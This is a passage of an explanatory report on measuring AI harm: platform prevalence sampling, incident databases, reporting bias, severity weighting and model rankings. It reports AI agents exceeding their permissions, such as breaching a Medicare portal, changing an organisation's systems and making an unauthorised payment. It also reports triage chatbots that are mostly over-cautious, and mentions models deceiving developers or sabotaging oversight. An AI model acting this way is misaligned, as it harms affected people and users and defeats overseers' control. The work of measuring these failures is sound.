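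*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes work at Facebook on estimating the share of posts (rather than views) that still broke a rule after automatic removal. For some policies the rate was as low as 1 in 100,000, and the company could collect only about 1,000 labels per policy per day. Pooling more than 30 days of labels would hide sudden rises, so the sample is limited to about 30,000. At the lowest rate, a random sample of that size would contain 0.3 violations on average.

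Bootstrapping, a common way to find the margin of error, involves drawing repeatedly from the labelled data and measuring how much the estimate varies. This fails if the data contain no violations, because every draw also contains none and the margin comes out as zero. Torabi and colleagues instead sort posts into K buckets by risk score, with K usually between 5 and 10. They start each bucket with an imaginary 1/K of a violation and 1/K of a non-violation, add the real labels, and weight the buckets by their share of all posts to get an overall estimate. They report the value that the true rate has a 97.5% chance of not exceeding.

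The resulting limit can be far above the true rate. If there are five buckets, a bucket with 1,000 labels and no violations gets an estimated rate of 0.2/1,000.4, or about 0.02%. That is about 20 times a true rate of 1 in 100,000, before adding any margin for uncertainty.

Upper limits like these depend mostly on how many views the company labelled. In a simple random sample of n views with no violations, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, so 6,000 views without a violation give a limit of 0.05%. If the true rate rose tenfold, from 0.001% to 0.01%, a new sample of 6,000 views would still contain no violations about 55% of the time, and the published limit would not change. Platforms can therefore track bullying to a hundredth of a percentage point and still miss a large change in one of the most serious types of violation.

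### Severity is in the formula but not in the figures

Prevalence counts views of mild and grave violations equally, just as an average failure rate counts all failures equally. Publishing a separate rate for each type of violation helps distinguish between types, but doesn't account for differences in severity within a type. Schultz compares an ordinary naked image with one a man posts to take revenge on a former partner. Both break Facebook's rule on nudity, but Facebook considers the second more harmful and moves it up the removal queue.

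Schultz also gives the formula that Facebook had in mind:

total impact = views of violating content × impact of violating content per view

This is expected harm with views as the unit. But Schultz says Facebook cannot compare impacts numerically, such as those of terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse. It sorts harms into categories and deals with the most urgent first, as an emergency room does. Moderators can use that order to decide what to look at next, but it can't be multiplied by a number of views, so Facebook's formula never produces a total.

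Meta's latest figures show that nudity on Facebook fell by about 3 views in 10,000 and violent and graphic content rose by about 5 between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, a combined rise of 2 in 10,000. Harm also rose unless a view of nudity does more than about 1.7 times the harm of a view of graphic violence. Few people would dispute that harm rose in this case, but readers can't make this comparison from a combined rate such as YouTube's, because it doesn't separate the types of content.

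Rates can also change without any change in what people see. YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, and its Violative View Rate rose slightly because more videos counted as violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because the company had changed how it trains reviewers and organises their work. A comparison over several years, such as the one between 2021 and 2026 above, is therefore only rough.

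### What carries over to language models

Most of the sampling method also works for chatbot conversations. A company can draw conversations at random, use a risk score to include more of the serious ones, correct the estimate for this oversampling, and have a language model label the results. Whenever it changes risk models, it can also re-estimate prevalence with both the old and the new one, as Pinterest does. If the two estimates differ by more than chance allows, something is wrong with the sampling.

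The weighting by views doesn't apply to chatbots, because a private conversation usually has one reader. On a platform, a single post can account for a million harmful views, and deleting it prevents any more. Deleting one harmful chatbot reply doesn't prevent others, so the company has to change the model that writes them or add a filter.

An evaluator also needs two labels where a platform needs one, because the model writes the replies. A platform labels whether a post breaks the rules, while an evaluator has to record both what the user needed and whether the reply met that need. OpenAI's published rate of harassment in the model's replies resembles a platform's prevalence, but its rate of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts doesn't, because a message from a suicidal user is not a failure.

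The comparison with air pollution also fails for some of the worst cases, because it assumes that harm comes from exposure and so grows with the number of views. Meta's apps sent 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases in the last quarter of 2025, and more than 660,000 of them concerned inappropriate interactions with children, such as an adult asking a child for sexual images. Even on a platform, such a message may have only one viewer. With chatbots, the person reading the reply may not be the victim. Someone who gets working instructions for a weapon can hurt many people who never see the conversation.

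## What incident reports can and cannot show

When a chatbot's reply leads to harm outside the conversation, the company's logs may not show it, but a newspaper, a court or a doctor may record it. An incident report is an account of one such event. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) classifies an event that caused harm as an incident, a serious incident or a disaster, depending on severity, and one that only plausibly could have caused harm as a hazard.

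Incident reports alone can't give a failure rate, because they don't include the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened. Airlines log every flight, so investigators can divide crashes by flights. But ten reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm could come from a thousand conversations about self-harm or from a hundred million.

### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database collects mostly media reports, submitted by the public or found by its editors. It reached incident number 1,618 at the end of July 2026, after adding 148 in three months. Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that clusters in the database partly reflect what its editors were researching. About 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of faked election videos there and worked backwards through the local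 press.

The number of incidents also depends on how much people use AI. Globaia, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. The number of chatbot users also grew enormously over that period, so harm per conversation could have fallen while the count rose.

Atherton's batch groups 11 incidents under chatbots and personal risks such as self-harm, and at least nine of them involve violence, threats or suicide. In the Claude logs, by contrast, mild distortion of users' beliefs was about 20 times as common as severe distortion. Journalists have little reason to report mild cases, such as a chatbot failing to correct a statistic.

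The OECD's monitor is larger and mostly automatic. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it takes in events from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models then pick out the incidents and hazards, and use up to three articles on each to fill in details such as the type of harm and its severity. In mid-November 2026 the monitor listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards.

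That total includes hazards as well as harms. Of 17 entries dated 12 November, eight were hazards, including a new Israeli cruise missile and a warning about jobs from a governor of the US Federal Reserve. Two of the eight covered suspected cheating with smart glasses in the same South Korean exam. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share can fall because journalists are writing more about other AI topics, such as companies' profits.

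The MIT *AI Incident Tracker* adds severity scores to the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates ten types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as often as two experts agree with each other. MIT also warns, in *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), that language models sometimes invent details and tend to bunch their ratings together. Better scoring would reduce those errors but would not add unreported incidents.

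### How reporting bias distorts the record

To illustrate the effect of selective reporting with invented numbers, suppose that people report 50% of grave failures and 0.1% of mild ones, and that one grave failure does as much harm as 200 mild ones.

| | Routine conversations | Crises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild failures | 100,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 |
| Grave failures | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| True harm | 110,000 | 11,000 | 121,000 |
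| Mild failures reported | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Grave failures reported | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Harm in the reports | 5,100 | 5,001 | 10,101 |

Incident reports can make grave failures look common even when they are rare. Only about 1 failure in 1,000 is grave, but grave failures account for a third of the reports. At the same reporting rates, they would account for 83% of reports if 1% of failures were grave, and 98% if 10% were.

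The reports also make rare inputs look more important than they are. Crises cause 9% of the harm in the example but half of the harm in the reports, because most of the harm in routine conversations comes from mild failures, which people hardly ever report. An evaluator who relied on the reports would also think that most failures in crises are grave, when 95% are mild.

Incident reports cannot show how many AI failures occur, because nobody knows what share of failures people report. If people were known to report half of all grave failures, 25 reports would imply about 50 failures. Pinterest can make this kind of correction when it oversamples risky posts because it sets the sampling chances itself. The share of AI failures that people report probably also varies by country, language and year.

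Incident reports can also understate the harm from some kinds of input, because victims may be unable to report it or may not know about it. Someone who has died can't report anything, a job applicant may never learn that software scored the application, and users who have adopted a false belief don't know they've been harmed. Suppose that people report only 1% of the grave failures in crises, with everything else in the table unchanged. Crises then account for about 2% of the harm in the reports, compared with the true 9%. So an evaluator can't simply give rare inputs less weight to correct for sensational news stories.

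### Cases that OpenAI has published

Developers can find failures that no outsider would notice. OpenAI set up a public page for cases of misbehaving AI agents after an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the page described 19 cases by 16 October.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for months, and Australia's prime minister called the situation "obviously unacceptable", according to Forlini's *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (2026). An internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and another model, while looking up public data, accessed and changed an organisation's internal systems. OpenAI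 rated both of these incidents as critical. During a test, a model also made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

These 19 cases show that agents can do such things, but not how often they do, because Forlini gives no figure for how many tasks OpenAI's agents carried out over the same months. Several happened while OpenAI was training or testing models, so they don't show how often customers' agents misbehave either.

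The dates are also hard to interpret. Most of the cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. Agents may have behaved worse in those two months, or OpenAI may have searched those months' records more thoroughly. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations. Like YouTube's count of removals, its count of cases could therefore rise just because detection has improved. A developer that doesn't monitor its agents or publish incidents will have no reported cases, but that isn't evidence that its agents are safer.

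### Cases in medical records

Unlike the databases, hospitals have a known number of patients. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for AI-related words in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder, then read the notes that matched. In 28 patients, or 0.013% of the 215,712, chatbot use had worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in ordinary ways, such as searching for recipes.

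Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new ones in only three.

Neither Bergson and colleagues' hospital data nor OpenAI's usage data shows how likely a chatbot user is to develop psychosis or get worse. Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013% is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, including people who never used a chatbot. OpenAI's figures are for signs of psychosis or mania, in 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users, and include people whom ChatGPT didn't make worse. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but the figures measure different things.

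Doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. That is about one case a month, up from one every four months before the release. The rise could mean that GPT-4o did more damage than earlier models. It could also reflect growing use of chatbots, or doctors who started asking patients about "AI psychosis" after reading about it. Bergson and colleagues say their study can't establish the cause.

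The total also depends on what researchers count. A Danish team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to PsyPost, and found 38 with documented harm from chatbots. That rate, about 0.07%, is five times Vanderbilt's, but the team counted suicidal thoughts and self-harm as well as delusions.

Doctors' experiences in their own clinics also vary. The psychiatrist John Torous told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that news coverage of AI psychosis would have led one to expect a wave of patients, but it never came. The Vanderbilt clinicians began their study because they had seen a rise in patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Both impressions are compatible with 28 cases in 40 months, which is few enough for most psychiatrists to see none but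 enough for clinicians at a large hospital to notice.

Medical records probably miss many cases. People who never see a psychiatrist don't appear in them, and neither do patients whose doctors don't ask. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, adds that some patients mention using a chatbot but not what they have told it. Their doctors then can't tell whether the chatbot reinforced a delusion.

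### What reporting laws will add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. These laws should produce reports of some cases that journalists would never hear about, such as a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

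But SB 53 leaves out most of the harm that chatbots do to individual users. Apart from deception of that kind, it covers deaths and injuries from stolen models or loss of control, and harm from catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It probably wouldn't cover a suicide after weeks of bad replies from a chatbot.

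The EU AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly. They include one person's death or serious harm to one person's health, even if the AI system led to it only indirectly. They also include serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents.

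None of the three laws requires exposure data, meaning the number of conversations, users or agent tasks in which the incident could have occurred. Reports under SB 53 include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Reports under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models come closer because they include related patterns such as data on near misses, but a count of near misses doesn't show how many conversations or tasks it was drawn from. If developers also had to state how many comparable conversations or tasks they handled in the same period, a regulator could at least calculate a minimum rate. The true rate could be much higher, since developers can only report what they detect.

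### Choosing what to test

An evaluator can learn from an incident without knowing how common it is. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only across the full range of real use, because testers don't think of them beforehand. A single credible report is enough to justify a new stratum of inputs, which the evaluator can test directly.

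The Vanderbilt cases, for example, suggest a narrower stratum than "users with psychosis". Most of the patients were in a first episode, and the chatbot usually amplified an idea they already had. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. An evaluator could write conversations in which a user describes a strange new experience and asks what it means. Tests that only simulate users with long-established delusions would miss these cases. The evaluator can then estimate the stratum's share of traffic from usage logs and its failure rate from the tests.

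Incident reports can also help evaluators set severity, because they show what happened after the conversation ended. Atherton's batch includes scams with faked voices or videos that cost individual victims about $2,000, $13,000, £140,000 and nearly $1 million, so a severity scale has to extend well beyond a few thousand dollars. But the average of these losses would be a poor estimate of the average loss across all such scams, since victims and journalists are more likely to report large ones.

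The AI's part in the harm is often uncertain as well. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some uncertainty about the cause, severity and extent of harm is unavoidable. For example, when a suicide follows months of conversations with a chatbot, it may never be clear how much the chatbot's replies contributed to the death.

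## Scoring severity and what it does to model rankings

To calculate expected harm, an evaluator needs a severity score for each failure. Evaluators choose these scores in very different ways, and the choice can change which model looks safer. In several published comparisons, though, it changes the ranking less than one might expect.

### Levels and numbers

The simplest severity scales only put failures in order. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), annotators label prompts and responses as safe, low, medium or high for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. An evaluator can use labels like these to count each model's high-severity failures, but to add up harm, they also have to decide how many low-severity failures are as bad as one high-severity one.

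Suppose one model has 90 low-severity failures and 10 high-severity ones, while another has 60 low and 40 medium. If the levels count as 1, 2 and 3, the first model does less harm, 120 against 140. If they count as 1, 10 and 100, it does more, 1,090 against 460. Both sets of numbers keep the levels in the same order, so anyone who averages level numbers is implicitly choosing weights.

Some researchers take their weights from experts. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models pick out the key details in air traffic controllers' instructions to pilots. Forty controllers in China, Singapore and India rated how serious it would be to miss or misread each kind of detail, and the researchers turned the average ratings into weights. An aircraft's callsign and its altitude each got 1.0, a radio frequency 0.4, and the name of the control unit to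 contact 0.2.

These weights express relative importance, not the chance of an accident. A wrong altitude counts as much as five wrong unit names, which seems far too little if the altitude error could cause a collision.

### Who does the rating

Different experts can give quite different weights. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, surveyed five controllers at Beijing Capital Airport. Conditions attached to an instruction, such as where to stop, got a weight of 0.95 in that study and 0.50 in the later one. The earlier study covered only aircraft on the ground, which may explain some of the difference.

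Clinicians also disagree about urgency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked 50 clinicians to rate how soon patients in written psychiatric cases needed care, using four levels from routine to emergency. Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level 63% of the time, and they agreed less on the two middle levels.

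Language models cost less than human raters but are less consistent. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scores answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication) in half-point steps. The average of three human raters had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.55 for the combined score of two model judges. The model judges also overstated severity. About a third of the errors they scored 2 deserved a lower score, compared with 14% for the human raters.

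### The chance that someone acts on a reply

A reply that explains how to build a nuclear weapon could contribute to enormous harm, but hardly anyone could follow the instructions. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose that severity scores should take this into account:

Expected Harm = severity × Pr(execution | model response)

The last term is the probability that the user carries out the harmful act, given the reply. This is narrower than expected harm as defined earlier, because it concerns a single reply and leaves out both traffic share and failure rate. An evaluator can include it by splitting severity in two:

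expected harm = Σ p·f·q·s

Here q is the chance that someone acts on a failed reply, and s is the harm if they do. If s is instead the average harm per failed reply, as in the example of Models A and B, it already includes q, and multiplying by q would count it twice.

Chen and colleagues estimate how hard it would be to act on a reply, based on the expertise, equipment and time required and the legal obstacles. They assume that people are less likely to act when it is harder, but don't measure how often people do act. A language model rates both difficulty and severity from 1 to 5, and people checked a sample of the difficulty ratings.

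The researchers then compared four benchmarks of harmful prompts with unsafe prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations. The average cost score, which reflects how hard a request would be to carry out, was between 1.5 and 2.1 on the benchmarks, but 1.35 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.13 in WildChat. The benchmark requests would therefore be harder to carry out, on average, than the unsafe requests ordinary users send.

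Models also seem to refuse harmful requests more reliably when they are harder to carry out. Among prompts with a severity of 3, one of OpenAI's open-weight models complied with 34% of the easiest to carry out and none of the hardest. Chen and colleagues call this inverse risk calibration, because the model complies most often with requests for the harms that people could most easily commit.

This is a good reason to test more low-cost requests, but it doesn't show that they carry most of the risk. Suppose each extra point of cost halves the chance of execution. If the severity levels are weighted 1 to 5, a request with severity 2 and the lowest cost has about six times the expected harm of a request with the highest severity and cost. If each severity level is instead ten times as bad as the one below, the high-cost request has about 60 times the expected harm of the low-cost one. The conclusion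 depends on how much worse each level is than the last, which a five-point scale doesn't specify. Real conversations also include few determined attackers, and a well-equipped group would find some high-cost requests much easier to carry out than an ordinary user would.

For bad advice, the chance of harm depends more on the user's circumstances than on skill or equipment. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has raters score how likely a particular user is to be harmed from 1 to 7, separately from severity. Telling someone with no income to take on a large debt gets a 7. The same advice might get a much lower score for a user with a good salary, so an evaluator who sees only the reply could easily misjudge the likelihood of harm.

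### Unlike harms in one score

A single score also has to make different kinds of harm comparable. SHARP, the test of 901 socially sensitive prompts described earlier, scores each reply from 0 to 1 for bias (B), unfairness (F), ethical problems (E) and factual unreliability (K). Abhishek and colleagues combine the four like this:

H = 1 − (1 − B)(1 − F)(1 − E)(1 − K)

L = −log(1 − H)

L is the risk score averaged for each model. A reply that scores 0.5 in all four categories gets an H of 0.94, about the same as a reply that scores 0.94 for bias and 0 in the other three. The formula treats these replies as equally harmful and gives bias the same weight as factual unreliability. Someone choosing a model for a hiring service might reasonably disagree with both assumptions.

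The total score also doesn't show what kind of harm a model does. On each model's worst 5% of prompts, bias makes up 44% of Llama 3.3 70B's score, while factual unreliability is the largest part of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, at 33%. If an evaluator doubled the weight on bias, Llama's score would rise more than Claude's.

The models' absolute scores differ more in the worst cases than on average, as Abhishek and colleagues argue, but the ratios between the scores are smaller. The highest-scoring model's average is almost 14 times the lowest-scoring model's, while its score on the worst 5% of prompts is only five times as high. The single swap between the two rankings, noted earlier, may be noise, because the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish some models with similar scores.

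### Models with equal accuracy and different errors

*ERRORQUAKE* deals with a single kind of harm, false statements, and asks whether models that make equally many errors make equally bad ones. Wang describes a set of 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, such as law, biology and finance, although the breakdown by difficulty adds up to only 4,000. The hardest questions include traps that tempt a model to invent an answer. Wang put the questions to 21 open-weight models, then summarised each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

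log₁₀ N(M ≥ m) = a − b·m

N is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. The slope b measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity increases, so a lower b means a heavier tail.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both gave wrong answers 58.6% of the time, but their slopes were 0.66 and 1.12. In the tail of the distribution, each extra point of severity makes errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. Using scores from the model judges, Wang found that 31 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes.

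Wang's headline figure is 85 pairs, based on human ratings. But the raters scored only 519 responses from 15 of the models, about 35 per model, and 15 models form only 105 pairs. It is hard to see how those ratings could support a count of 85 out of 210, so 31 pairs is the safer figure.

A clear difference in slope doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in the number of severe errors. Wang also calculated what share of the errors with a severity of at least 1 had a severity of at least 3. That share differed by more than 1.5 percentage points in only four pairs of equally accurate models, and it was almost unrelated to b across the 21 models. One reason is that b describes only the shape of the tail above a cut-off that varies from model to model. A model with a heavy tail can still make few severe errors if few of its errors reach the cut-off.

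The results also depend on how fine the scale is. When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking by b had a Spearman correlation of only 0.43 with the original (1 means two rankings are identical, and about 0 means they are unrelated). With five levels, the correlation was 0.16. The cut-off also matters, since larger models had heavier tails with Wang's usual method but lighter tails with a fixed cut-off of 1.5. So models of equal accuracy can differ in how severe their errors are, but b is too sensitive to the scale and cut-off to be used for deciding which one to release.

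### Air traffic control

The air traffic studies test the same idea where the consequences of an error are easier to define. Models that extract details are usually scored with F1, which combines the share of details the model finds with the share of its answers that are right. F1 gives a wrong altitude the same weight as a wrong unit name.

Chang and colleagues propose a score that a model can't rescue by getting the easy details right. For each action in an instruction, it is

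score = exp( Σ w·log(ε + m) / Σ w )

where w is a detail's weight, m is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if not, and ε is 0.00001. Suppose an instruction has two details of equal weight and the model misses one. An ordinary average would be 0.5, but this score is about 0.003. In an example from the paper, a wrong altitude gives 0.02, compared with 0.68 for a weighted average.

Eight models attempted 500 real instructions without special training. GPT-5.4 had the best F1, 0.74, and a consequence-based score of 0.54. For Qwen3-8B, the same scores were 0.31 and 0.11. Chang and colleagues conclude that the usual scores overestimate reliability, but the two scales aren't directly comparable. The consequence-based scores are lower because of a harsher rule for combining details, not because of the severity weights. With the weights added, an ordinary score for matching details was slightly higher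 than F1 for all eight models, which suggests that they made somewhat fewer mistakes on the details that mattered most.

The harsher rule seems closer to expert opinion. When controllers rated 200 of the models' outputs for acceptability, their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the consequence-based score and 0.44 with F1. The order of the models changed mainly in the middle, where Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from sixth to fourth and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to sixth.

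The earlier study found larger changes in ranking among 11 models. DeepSeek's model fell from fifth on F1 to ninth on the risk score, while GPT-5.1 rose from sixth to third. The study also shows how an average can conceal a rare, serious weakness. Runways made up only 1.4% of the labelled details, but controllers gave them nearly the highest weight, and some models identified fewer than 20% of them correctly.

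Models with similar consequence-based scores can still differ widely in how often they underestimate danger. In a second task, Chang and colleagues asked models to judge how dangerous it was when a pilot repeated an instruction incorrectly. GPT-4o mini underestimated the danger in 46% of cases and Qwen-Plus in 5%, although their consequence-based scores on the first task were almost the same. A low rate of underestimation doesn't show that a model judges danger accurately, either. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, 3%, but chose the right level of danger only 24% of the time because it usually rated the danger too high.

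### Emergencies and milder cases

The same trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms appears in medical triage, where a chatbot advises patients how soon to get care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases. Each had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms. Half of the cases had a single correct answer:

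| Correct advice | Responses | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 7% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 23% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 52% |

The overall error rate was 34%, well below the rate for emergencies. Most errors were over-cautious advice to people who could have stayed at home, and only a fifth were missed emergencies. In this test, the overall rate would make the tool look safer than it was for the sickest patients.

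But the 52% comes from four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the tool on four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, and it missed none of them in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets lowers the rate of missed emergencies to 17%. Because the rate depends so much on which emergencies are included, an evaluator can't treat "emergencies" as one uniform stratum.

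The rate also depends on how researchers ask for and score the answers. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on one version of each of the four emergency cases. With the original prompts, which required a letter from A to D, the models missed 17%. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, they missed 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a letter, they missed 21%.

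In every free-text answer that counted as a miss, the model told the patient to get care the same day, and in many it also said when to go straight to the emergency department. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges scored these answers as "within 24–48 hours". A doctor considered 20 of 23 sampled free-text answers safe, though most of the sample was not about these emergencies. The models may also have given different advice in different formats, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues can't fully separate that from the effect of scoring. Either way, a scale with a gap near its most serious level can cause reasonable advice to be scored as a missed emergency.

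Psychiatric cases showed almost the opposite pattern. Across 15 chatbots, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that only 5.5% of emergency responses recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Of all 786 errors, 763 were over-cautious. The chatbots did worst on patients who needed an assessment within a week, with only 20% of responses correct. In this study, average accuracy understates how well the chatbots handled emergencies.

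Accuracy on this test mostly measures over-caution. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies, but it would waste doctors' time and might lead users to ignore its advice. A severity scale for triage therefore needs to penalize false alarms as well as missed emergencies. Over the whole test, the 23 missed emergencies do more harm than the 763 false alarms only if a missed emergency is more than 33 times as harmful as a false alarm.

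### When rankings agree

The strongest evidence that ordinary failures can predict a model's ranking on serious ones comes from an OpenAI paper, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 prompts from WildChat to 15 models made by four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking then flagged any reply containing behaviour it considered misaligned, without a fixed list of faults or any weighting for severity.

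The researchers compared the resulting order with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations. It tests for high-stakes behaviour such as deception, help with misuse and attempts to undermine human oversight. Eleven models appeared in both sets. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

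| Study | Models | Ordinary score | Severity-sensitive score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheahan and Carroll | 11 | Faults in WildChat replies | Petri | 0.97 |
| Abhishek and colleagues | 11 | Mean risk | Mean of worst 5% of prompts | 0.99 |
| Chang and colleagues, later study | 8 | F1 | Consequence-based score | 0.88 |
| Chang and colleagues, earlier study | 11 | F1 | Risk score | 0.80 |

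The last three correlations are calculated from the scores in the papers. Each compares two ways of scoring the same replies, so they are less impressive than they look. The agreement between WildChat and Petri is more striking because they use entirely different conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. One is that models have a broad tendency to behave well or badly, so a model with fewer everyday faults is also less likely to deceive people or resist oversight. If so, evaluators could learn a lot about rare, serious behaviour from cheap tests of ordinary conversations.

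The more cautious explanation is that common faults largely determine the overall Petri score too. A model might lose points in Petri's scenarios for inventing facts, following instructions poorly or complying too readily, even though those scenarios are designed to test for worse behavior. In that case, the two tests agree because both measure general quality, and neither score is strong evidence about the rarest failures. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right.

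One way to test this is to rank the models again using only Petri's most serious findings, such as sabotage of oversight. If WildChat results still predicted the order, that would support a broad tendency. If the correlation fell sharply, common faults would probably explain most of the agreement, although noise from a small number of serious findings could also lower the correlation.

Another possible weakness is that the judge is an OpenAI model and may favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the order of the 15 models, but o3 could have the same bias. The researchers also had to infer the names of some models on the Petri chart from their release dates.

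Two rankings with a correlation of 0.97 can still disagree about which of two similar models is better, because the correlation can come largely from models that differ greatly in quality and are easy to rank consistently. A company deciding on a release usually compares a new model with a similar one. A ranking also doesn't measure how much harm the best model does.

### Finding where two models swap places

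An evaluator who is unsure about severity can work out how far the weights would have to change before the ranking did. In the invented example, the conversations outside crises contribute 0.0386 to Model A's expected harm and 0.0579 to Model B's. Crises add their share of traffic times the model's crisis failure rate times S, the severity of a crisis failure, so the totals are

A: 0.0386 + 0.001 × 0.10 × S

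B: 0.0579 + 0.001 × 0.01 × S

Setting them equal shows where the earlier figure of 214 comes from:

S = (0.0579 − 0.0386) / (0.001 × 0.09) ≈ 214

B does less harm if one failed crisis conversation is worse than 214 failed routine ones, so the evaluator doesn't need to know whether the ratio is 1,000 or 20,000. If some raters put it at 100 and others at 1,000, the ranking is unresolved, and the evaluator should report that instead of picking a number in the middle.

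The swap point also depends on the other weights. The example gave failures in personal advice a severity of 20, and B is worse at advice, so a higher figure there helps A:

| Severity of an advice failure | Crisis severity at which A and B swap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 111 |
| 8 | 149 |
| 20 | 214 |
| 100 | 650 |

Errors in the failure rates also move the swap point. If the evaluator had tested only 100 crisis conversations per model and seen 10 failures from A and one from B, the gap between their failure rates could plausibly be about 3 to 15 percentage points, which would put the swap point between roughly 130 and 690. B would still rank higher at a severity of 5,000, so more crisis tests wouldn't change the decision.

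The same calculation applies to Weilnhammer and colleagues' psychiatric cases, which included 28 emergencies and 84 less urgent cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 25 percentage points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made 29 fewer errors on the less urgent cases but missed one more emergency, so it does more harm only if a missed emergency is more than 29 times as bad as an error on a less urgent case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4. It made eight more errors on the less urgent cases but missed two fewer emergencies, so it does less harm if a missed emergency is more than four times as bad as one of those errors.

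These swap points apply to a test in which a quarter of the cases are emergencies. If emergencies were 1% of real cases and the failure rates stayed the same, the swap point would be about 960 for the two Gemini models and 130 for the two Claude models. The Gemini comparison also depends on a single emergency. If the newer model had got it right, it would have been at least as good as the older one at any severity.

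## Replaying ordinary traffic to estimate failure rates

To calculate expected harm, an evaluator needs to know how severe failures are and how often they happen in real use. The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw replies at random from a company's logs, grade them, and divide the number of failures by the number of replies graded. A random sample reflects the mix of inputs in real use, so the evaluator doesn't have to correct the estimate. But if failures are rare, the sample may contain none.

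### The rule of three

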